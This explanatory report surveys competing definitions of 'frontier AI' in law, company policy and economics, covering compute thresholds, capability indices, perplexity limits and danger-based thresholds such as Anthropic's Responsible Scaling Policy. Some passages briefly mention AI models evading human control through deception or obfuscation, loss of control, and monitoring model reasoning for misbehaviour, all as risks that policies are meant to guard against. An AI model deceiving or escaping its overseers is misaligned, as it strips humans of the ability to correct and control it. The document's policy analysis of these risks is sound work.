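# Definitions of Frontier AI in Policy and Economics

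## What "frontier AI" refers to and what a definition is for

"Frontier AI" refers to the most advanced artificial intelligence of its time. Legislators use the term to decide which developers owe safety duties, and AI companies use it for the models they compete over. Economists study much of the same technology but mostly classify it by what it does, how a firm obtains it and what the firm uses it for. The term has no agreed definition, and the choice between competing definitions matters in practice because each covers a different set of systems.

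### Models, systems and applications

An AI model is a trained network that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer or an X-ray into a probability of cancer. During training, an algorithm adjusts a vast number of numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs improve, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model. An AI system is one or more models together with the software, tools and permissions that make them usable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. An AI application is a system used for a particular purpose in a particular business function, such as a chatbot that handles a retailer's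 refund requests.

Whether a definition covers models or systems matters in law because a duty on a model falls on its developer, while a duty on a system can reach the firm that deploys it. Rule-makers often leave this unclear. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) collects 52 official definitions of general-purpose AI or a closely related concept from jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Half describe a model, and only four clearly describe a system. Another eight use the word "system" but list properties that belong to models.

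Models also differ in range. A narrow model does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A "general-purpose AI model", the legal term in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. "Foundation model" means nearly the same thing, but emphasizes that other people adapt the model to many uses after a developer trains it on broad data. Most definitions treat frontier AI as a subset of general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues explain that generality concerns the range of tasks a model can do, whereas the frontier concerns its capability relative to other models of the day. A general-purpose model can therefore be far from the frontier. Definitions differ on whether a narrow model can be at the frontier.

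### Compute, distillation and open weights

Several definitions depend on how much calculation went into a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, compares counting these operations to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model. It is easy to confuse with the speed of chips, which engineers rate in operations per second. A data centre that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

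Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time someone runs it. It used to get little attention in discussions of capability. Developers have since built reasoning systems, which generate intermediate steps before they answer and do better on hard problems when they have more inference compute. A model with the same weights can therefore perform at different levels depending on how much compute it uses to answer.

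Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text, images or other data. Post-training refines the model, for instance through further training on chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that gains in capability were coming increasingly from post-training and inference compute, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more pre-training. This shift complicates attempts to estimate a model's ability from the size of its pre-training run.

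Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It is cheap, and some researchers have produced highly capable students with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation alone cannot advance the state of the art, because it needs a teacher that has already reached that level, but it spreads the teacher's abilities quickly, even when the teacher's developer has kept the weights secret.

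Not every developer keeps model weights secret. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them and users can remove safeguards more easily. At the end of 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A year is a short lag for a regulator but a long one for an AI company, so it is not obvious whether such models should count as frontier AI.

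### How the term entered policy

"Frontier AI" entered policy in 2023 through a research paper, an industry body and a summit. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) used the term for highly capable foundation models that could endanger public safety. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023). Their definition, reproduced in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, did not mention danger and required a model to exceed the most advanced existing models. Only organisations that developed and deployed such models could join. The British government then organised its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park around the term. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*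 defined frontier AI slightly more broadly, as models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day.

So "frontier" had at least two meanings within months. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post written before the summit on a forum for effective altruists, explained how they classify models differently over time. If "frontier" means the best available now, GPT-4 qualified in 2023 but would presumably stop qualifying once a much stronger successor arrived. A model that is powerful by 2023 standards would still qualify years later if the word means dangerous, even if such models had become ordinary.

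Three years later, there was still "no single agreed definition" of frontier AI, as Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues wrote in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (November 2026). They group the proposed definitions by whether they use relative capability, capability combined with risk, training compute, or a mixture of these. They also record the view that the term is hype, which draws attention from present harms to hypothetical ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, from the same month, defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold and a boundary that shifts with the tools and permissions a model receives. Bengio and colleagues, whose report had guidance from more than 100 experts, offer only a working definition of frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI.

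Lawmakers have mostly not resolved this vagueness where it matters, in binding law. Of the twenty binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues found, fifteen impose duties relevant to general-purpose AI without defining it. Guidance and strategy documents, which are not binding, define it far more often.

### Three jobs for a definition

How to define frontier AI depends on what the definition is for. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI, distinguishes the purposes of building the technology, studying it and regulating it. Building doesn't require a definition, because engineers can train a model without deciding whether to call it "frontier". Studying AI includes both measuring it and explaining what makes it valuable, and these two tasks need different categories. That leaves three uses for a definition, which are measuring AI, explaining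 its value and regulating it.

One use of a definition is to set the scope of a law, which determines who must report, test or disclose. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to be able to tell before training whether a planned model will fall under the rules. That favours a definition based on features of the training process, which developers plan in advance, over one based on test scores, which are available only once the model exists. They concede that their own definition is too imprecise for this use. Leaving the term undefined is also risky, because courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean by "frontier AI".

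Definitions are also used to sort things for measurement. Statisticians need stable categories so that they can compare this year's count with last year's. A definition tied to the best current models works badly for this purpose. In a survey of firms that use frontier AI, for example, the measured share could fall sharply on the day a developer releases a much stronger model, even though no firm has changed what it does. The choice of category can also affect the result. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cites research by Murdick and others showing that the definition of "AI research" affects which metrics analysts use to judge which country is ahead.

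The remaining use of a definition is to help explain where value comes from. To study why AI pays off in one firm and not in another, economists need categories that match the causes, and the strength of the underlying model is only one possible cause. Ravindran and colleagues argue that some buyers get more capability than their problem requires. In those cases, an economist who knows that a firm uses a frontier model can infer more about the firm's spending than about its returns.

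### What a definition covers, and the two ways it can go wrong

People can agree on the wording of a definition and still disagree about which systems it covers. In 2023, for example, the British discussion paper counted the models underlying ChatGPT as frontier AI. Gradient Institute's *AI Safety Summit Policy Recommendations* (2023), written for the same summit by an Australian research body, said that ChatGPT did not qualify, whether it used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

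Two more recent sources classify the French company Mistral differently. Sexton included its Mistral Large 3 in a list of seven frontier models in May 2026. Schwab and colleagues, with a cut-off at the end of July, treated France as having no frontier developer because outside estimates put the training compute of Mistral's models below 10²⁶ operations. Neither was mistaken, since Sexton was listing the state of the art while Schwab and colleagues were applying a threshold from a Californian statute.

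Jonas Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) gives the standard account of how a legal definition can cover too much or too little. A definition is over-inclusive if it includes cases that do not need regulating, given the regulation's objective, and under-inclusive if it omits cases that the regulation should have reached. Schuett also asks that a definition be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, which makes over- and under-inclusion harder to avoid. For example, a single number is precise and easy to apply, but it rarely matches what a legislator cares about.

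Definitions that rely on proxies caused problems for policymakers before AI. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips kept getting faster, so officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. The controls became steadily worse at keeping computing power from adversaries, and they may also have held back American industry. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s had the opposite problem because its wording was too narrow. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

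Drafters face a tradeoff between covering harmless models and missing dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues expect any definition of frontier AI to cover too much, because nobody can reliably predict which models will turn out to be dangerous. They want clear exemptions so that small and academic developers know they are not covered.

A definition can be over-inclusive or under-inclusive only relative to a purpose. For example, a definition that leaves out software that reads medical scans would not weaken a law against AI-assisted weapons development, but it would be badly under-inclusive for a study of where AI creates value in hospitals.

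### Six test systems

Abstract definitions are easier to judge against particular cases. Six will serve, chosen to differ in strength, range, origin and layer:

- A leading closed model, general in purpose and among the strongest on the market, whose developer sells access and keeps the weights.
- An open-weight model of the same general kind, some months behind the leaders, which anyone can download and modify.
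- A small model distilled from a leader, cheap to run and good at much of what its teacher does.
- A coding agent, a system that writes and tests software with little supervision, built by a firm that buys its model from someone else.
- A specialist protein-design model, trained on biological data and useless for drafting a letter.
- A mammography reader, which looks for signs of cancer in breast X-rays and does nothing else.

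Almost any useful definition of frontier AI should include the closed leader, and any definition that requires generality should exclude the mammography reader. The wording starts to matter for cases between them, such as the coding agent. Sexton classes OpenAI's Codex and similar products as agentic systems, not frontier models, and expects that rules written for models won't cover them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of leading developers, includes systems as well as models in its definition. The agent's builder may not have trained any model, yet the tools and permissions it adds determine much of what the purchased model can do.

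The protein-design model is hard to classify for a different reason, which is that experts disagree about whether it is narrow. Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structure of diverse classes of molecules as general-purpose AI, because users can adapt them to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing new peptides. Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models from the frontier even when they are dangerous, and prefer to leave them to more targeted regulation. As an example of the danger, they cite an experiment in which researchers set a narrow drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* put both frontier AI and some specific narrow AI with dangerous capabilities on the summit's agenda, but described them separately.

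## The frontier as the most capable models at a given time

Many definitions of frontier AI count a model as frontier if it is about as capable as the best models at the time, so whether it qualifies depends partly on what other developers release. These relative definitions differ in how they measure capability, how far behind the best a model may be, whether they cover systems as well as models, and whether a model has to be good at many things or only one.

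### The main relative definitions

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It didn't specify a test for this, and on a strict reading only the best model and any that tie with it qualify. The government probably meant to include more, since its *Frontier AI* discussion paper counted the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard all as frontier AI. The paper excluded AlphaGo, AlphaFold and DALL·E 3, which play Go, predict protein structures and generate images respectively, because none of them could do a wide enough range of tasks.

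The word "today's" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the day someone applies the definition or to October 2023. On the second reading, the threshold stays permanently at the level of GPT-4, and many later models meet it.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reuses the British definition but drops "today's" and covers "models or systems". The commitments apply only to frontier AI, so how much each company promised depends on the definition. The signatories ranged from OpenAI and Google to IBM, Samsung and the Korean internet company Naver, and probably not all of them had a model that matched the world's best. Under a strict reading of the definition, a company whose models were a year behind could sign without committing to anything.

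The definition in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* allows a longer lag. A general-purpose model counts as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) or assessments of high-risk capabilities, so a model could qualify through its dangerous skills alone. The Forum uses this definition for membership and deliberately made it broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work.

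*Frontier AI Auditing* sets its threshold at the best performance of a year ago on a broad set of general tests, which is nearly the same as the Forum's threshold. The main difference is that it covers systems as well as models. Its "state of the art" could also include models that developers use only in-house, which don't affect the Forum's threshold because they aren't widely deployed.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a committee of mainly Chinese companies and institutes with some foreign members, gives the broadest definition. It includes the leading models in specialised fields, agents built on frontier models, groups of these agents that work together, and robots. It mentions no test for frontier status and no limit on how far a model can lag behind the most capable ones and still qualify.

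Epoch AI, a research organisation with a database of more than 3,600 models, instead defines a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute when it came out. A model keeps that label permanently, which suits historical statistics. The ranking depends on estimates of training compute, so it can be unclear which model came fifth. Epoch AI treats its most confident estimates as accurate to within a factor of three in either direction, and its most speculative ones to within a factor of thirty.

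| Definition | Yardstick | Permitted lag | Models or systems | General or specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | Capability, no test named | None on a strict reading | Models | General |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Capability, no test named | None on a strict reading | Both | General |
| Frontier Model Forum | Benchmarks or high-risk assessments | 12 months from wide deployment | Models | General |
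| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Broad set of general benchmarks | One year | Both | General |
| World Internet Conference | Capability, no test named | Not stated | Both, including robots | Either |
| Epoch AI | Training compute | Top five at release | Models | No requirement |

The closed leader among the six test systems meets every capability definition. The open-weight model, which is some months behind, fails a strict reading of the British definition but meets both 12-month rules. The small distilled model can also meet those rules if it keeps enough of its teacher model's general ability, but Epoch AI's ranking would almost certainly exclude it because its training took little computation. The British and Forum definitions cover only the model underlying the coding agent, whereas the Seoul wording can cover the whole product.

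The protein-design model qualifies only under the World Internet Conference's wording, and only if it leads its field. Taken literally, that wording also covers the best model for reading mammograms, because reading mammograms is a specialised domain. The committee adds that frontier AI "typically" has a broadly capable foundation model at its core, so it allows exceptions. A definition that covers the leader in every specialism could include hundreds of systems with little in common.

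### How a model leaves the class without getting worse

Suppose three companies release three models, and some index of general capability gives them the scores below. The names and numbers are invented.

| Model | Score | Wide release | Leaves on the strict British reading | Leaves under the Forum's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 140 | 1 January 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 1 July 2026 |
| Birch | 150 | 1 July 2025 | 1 March 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
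| Cedar | 162 | 1 March 2026 | Still in | Still in |

Alder scores 140 throughout. On the strict reading, it leaves the class after six months, on the day Birch comes out. Under the Forum's rule, it has to beat only other models that have been in wide use for a year, so it stays in the class until Birch's first anniversary on 1 July 2026. If a fourth company releases a model that scores 145 in August 2026, that model never enters the class, although it is stronger than Alder, which was in the class five weeks earlier.

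Defining the frontier as the most capable models at a given time makes planning difficult. A developer about to start a long training run can't know whether the finished model will fall under the rules, because that depends on what rivals release in the meantime. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to know this before training. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts this drawback, at least for research and exploratory policy work, to focus on what systems can do. It grants that proxies such as computing power, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

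The same lag in months also means a larger capability gap when the field moves faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. If the class allows a lag of one year, an open-weight model 10 points behind the leader would be included at the faster rate but not at the slower one. So if progress slowed sharply, very few systems would remain in scope, a problem that *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges.

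### How to measure general capability

The scores in the example make sense only if someone can reduce general ability to one number. No single benchmark does this. A coding test, for example, measures only coding. Averaging across benchmarks doesn't work well either, because developers test their models on different benchmarks, and a model that wasn't tested on the hard ones gets an inflated average.

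Composite indices deal with this through item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* outlines how it works for AI. Each model has an unknown ability *A*. Each benchmark has an unknown difficulty *D*, on the same scale as ability. In the standard form of the method a benchmark also has a slope *s*, which describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is then:

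score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known results. This method can work even when many results are missing. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius, so it makes sense to say that one model is ten points ahead of another but not that it is ten per cent better.

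The formula also explains why benchmarks become saturated, the term researchers use when the leading models score so close to full marks that a benchmark can no longer distinguish them. On a benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, a model with ability 140 scores 50% and one with ability 150 scores 73%, while a model with ability 170 scores 95% and one with ability 180 scores 98%. The same ten-point improvement in ability adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the range but only 3 near the top. On a test of fifty questions, 3 percentage points is one or two questions, which could easily be luck.

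AI systems now saturate tests quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. Tests without a maximum score can also become too easy. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured in human working time. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more, near the limit of what it could measure without writing new tasks.

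An index can stay useful longer than any one benchmark because researchers can add harder tests and link them to the old ones. But its scores are least certain for the strongest models, which are the ones a relative definition has to identify. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval extends further above the score than below it, as one would expect when a model does almost as well as the available tests can measure. Models with similar scores can also be hard to rank. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, but their intervals overlap, so the index can't show with much confidence whether one "outperforms" the other.

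The index also has more than one version. Anthropic calculates its own using some internal benchmarks, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's results, notes that these scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The analysis estimated from Anthropic's graph that the company's best score rose by about 8 points in the two months to April 2026, a gain that had previously taken about six months. A law that relied on an index would have to specify whose version to use, which benchmarks to include, and what happens when a recalculation changes the scores.

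### Perplexity as a capability limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by how well they predict text, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmark questions. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. If it assigns probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The model's loss is the average over a long text, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

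OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7. By the time it had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, models had begun to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

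Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki would base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements". On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader case for such limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

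Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to work on shared measures, and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. Kaplan argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. First, it does not account for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1, for example, have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, a gap of roughly a year of progress at the pace Epoch AI measured. Second, a cap on pre-training alone would lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous route, according to The Rupture Brief.

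Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pre-training. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity highly useful, mainly for tracking one developer's models over time.

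Comparing developers is harder because each company tests on its own private code and splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 60. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their average losses are 0.60 and 0.50, so the second wrongly looks better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that this would make Anthropic's models, which use more tokens per word, appear closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Measuring loss per character on an agreed test text would remove most of this distortion, but it would not address Kaplan's objection about later training.

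A cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, based on an estimate in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models whose underlying models had the same perplexity, index scores still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval, 35% to 75%). The cap might slow progress less than that, because developers would move money and staff into post-training and inference compute. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models.

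Unlike the definitions in the table, a perplexity limit is absolute, so a model that crosses it stays across it when the leaders advance. This avoids the odd result of Alder's exit, but perplexity measures only one stage of how developers now build capable models. It also does not capture changes to the coding agent, whose builder can add tools and permissions without changing the purchased model's loss.

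### Danger does not fall when the leaders advance

Alder could do as much harm on 2 July 2026 as on 30 June. If it could help someone write malware, it still can, and by then it is probably cheaper and more people have it. But a law based on the Forum's rule would release Alder's developer from any duty that depended on frontier status. This is the main objection to relative definitions, and it is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

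Supporters of a moving threshold usually reply that it keeps the number of covered models small. Maldonado's essay for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. No model on the market had crossed that threshold when American officials first adopted it in 2023. If it stayed fixed, a rule meant for a handful of systems would impose audits and reports on hundreds, many of which pose no catastrophic risk. Ravindran and colleagues likewise note that a threshold pegged to the biggest training runs could limit how many models regulators have to oversee. The EU's AI Act also refers to the most advanced models when it defines "high-impact capabilities".

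The projection shows that a fixed threshold would cover many models, but it doesn't show that those models would be harmless. If today's leading models are dangerous, two hundred equally capable models in 2030 are a bigger problem than five, unless defences have improved by then. Keeping the class small saves regulators and companies work, which matters, but the size of the class isn't evidence about risk.

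A better argument for a moving line is that surprises come from the newest models. Nobody knows in advance what the strongest model yet will be able to do, but by the time the two-hundredth model reaches the same level, regulators will have had years of experience with equally capable models. This supports using a relative definition for duties to test new models and report the results, but it does not justify letting a developer stop guarding against a danger that testing has already found.

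Some supporters of relative definitions accept part of this. Maldonado wants the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to keep updating the definition but base it on the capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a system could come into scope through either its general capability or its abilities in a particular area of risk. Under that arrangement, Alder would lose its place among the leaders in July 2026, but its abilities could still make it subject to audits.

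## The frontier as models able to cause severe harm

If Alder matters because of the harm it could do, a definition can refer to that harm directly. Anderljung and colleagues did this in 2023, defining frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. By "severe" they meant significant physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, through misuse or accident. Their examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

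Under this definition, Alder would stay in the class for as long as it could do these things, whatever other developers released. Even the best model in the world would fall outside the class if it could not cause severe harm.

As far as Anderljung and colleagues could tell in July 2023, no deployed foundation model had capabilities dangerous enough to cause severe harm, so a definition limited to models that had them would have covered nothing. They defined frontier models as those that *could* have such capabilities, because developers need to take many of the proposed precautions before anyone knows what a model can do. To find these models, they suggested starting with those that advance the state of the art. At first, their definition would therefore have covered much the same models as a relative one. Once researchers had found a dangerous system, however, regulators could cover any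 training run likely to reproduce its abilities, even one well behind the leaders.

They also considered exempting any model expected to be weaker than the strongest one that testers had shown to be safe. If that model had scored 140, a planned model expected to score 130 would be exempt. The rule would cover fewer models as testers cleared stronger ones. But a model can be weaker overall and still be stronger at something dangerous, perhaps because its developer used better data or a new algorithm. The rule also becomes much less useful once the leading models fail the tests, because there is then no obvious way to raise the safe baseline.

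### The American definition of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 put a danger-based definition into official use, under the name "dual-use foundation model". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces the definition. It covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and uses across a wide range of contexts. The risk clause added that the model must perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a "serious risk" to the country's security, its economy, or the health or safety of the public. The order gave three examples of how a model might do this:

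- making it much easier for non-experts to build, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many kinds of target
- allowing a model to escape human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Because of the wording about modification, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests still met the definition if someone else could easily undo that training. The order also covered models that came with technical safeguards against misuse.

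The clause had no figures for "serious risk" or for how well a model had to perform, so a company could not easily tell from it whether to report a model. The order instead used a temporary compute threshold to determine which models had to be reported.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The two main ways to make "dangerous" more precise are risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A capability threshold is an ability that would make a model unacceptably risky without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of providing clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

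An example with invented numbers shows how the two can disagree. Suppose that 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, that a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds

20 × 0.004 × 10,000 = 800 expected deaths a year.

If only two groups try, the model adds 80 expected deaths a year. If 20 groups try but safeguards prevent 95% of them from getting useful help, it adds 40. A limit of 100 would rule out the model in the first case and allow it in the other two. A capability threshold would treat all three cases alike, because the model has the same abilities in each.

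A laboratory test can at best estimate the rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, not how many groups will attempt an attack or how many people it would kill. Aviation regulators have decades of data on flights and crashes, but AI has little comparable history, and the Forum adds that AI could fail in unprecedented ways. Setting a risk threshold would also require stating how much expected harm is acceptable, a decision the Forum thinks calls for discussion well beyond the companies.

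These difficulties explain why most developers use capability thresholds. The Forum, whose members are developers, presents them as a compromise because they are more closely tied to harm than training compute is and easier to measure than risk. It concedes that they can miss how people use a system after release. In its framework of February 2025, Meta tried to address this by starting from intolerable outcomes and asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that leads to one. On a strict reading, a model would pass if a rival's model already offered the same help.

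OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all use capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls, as Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open unprecedented ones. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and in September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation.

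### One threshold from scenario to safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has several thresholds, including one concerning known types of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as current on 2 December.

In the threat scenario, a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, tries to make or obtain such a weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help them.

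The policy doesn't set a specific test or passing score. Earlier versions specified evaluations in advance, but Anthropic stopped doing so in October 2024. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold itself, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Its staff now have to make a case from whatever evidence they consider best. To assess biological risk for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used experts who probed the model for dangerous help, automated evaluations, and two "uplift trials". An uplift trial typically compares the results of people who have access to the model with those of people who don't, and the difference is the uplift.

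Anthropic decided to "treat" the later Mythos 5 as having the capabilities in question. A developer can do this without proving that a model has crossed the threshold, and doing so makes sense when the evidence is close and the safeguards already exist.

The required safeguards include classifiers, separate AI models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Trusted users, such as vetted biologists, can get exemptions. Anthropic also promises to watch for signs of real misuse, protect the weights from theft and pay outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. It recommends that every AI developer make a strong argument that its models won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether those people use the product or steal the model.

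A higher threshold covers novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The scenario is a team with millions of dollars whose members have recent doctorates from top programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace a type of specialist when only a few hundred exist worldwide. Anthropic compares the team's prospects with what the team could do using the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise as AI improves.

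Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5 nor its successor, Mythos 5.1, crossed this higher threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, noted that the judgement relied heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for this threshold was an RNA design task from May 2026. Human trials are probably better evidence than automated tests, but they are slow, and a company that releases models every few weeks will find it hard to repeat them for each release.

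A company can also rewrite its own thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, saying it did so to track the threat more closely. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and omits other ways a model could help.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version promises a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. The company argues that the world could end up less safe if it paused while less careful rivals carried on. It can still pause in other cases, and on 30 November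 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Which harms governments count

According to GovAI, company frameworks like these served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. This helps explain why the official lists of harms look similar.

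The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
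- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers.

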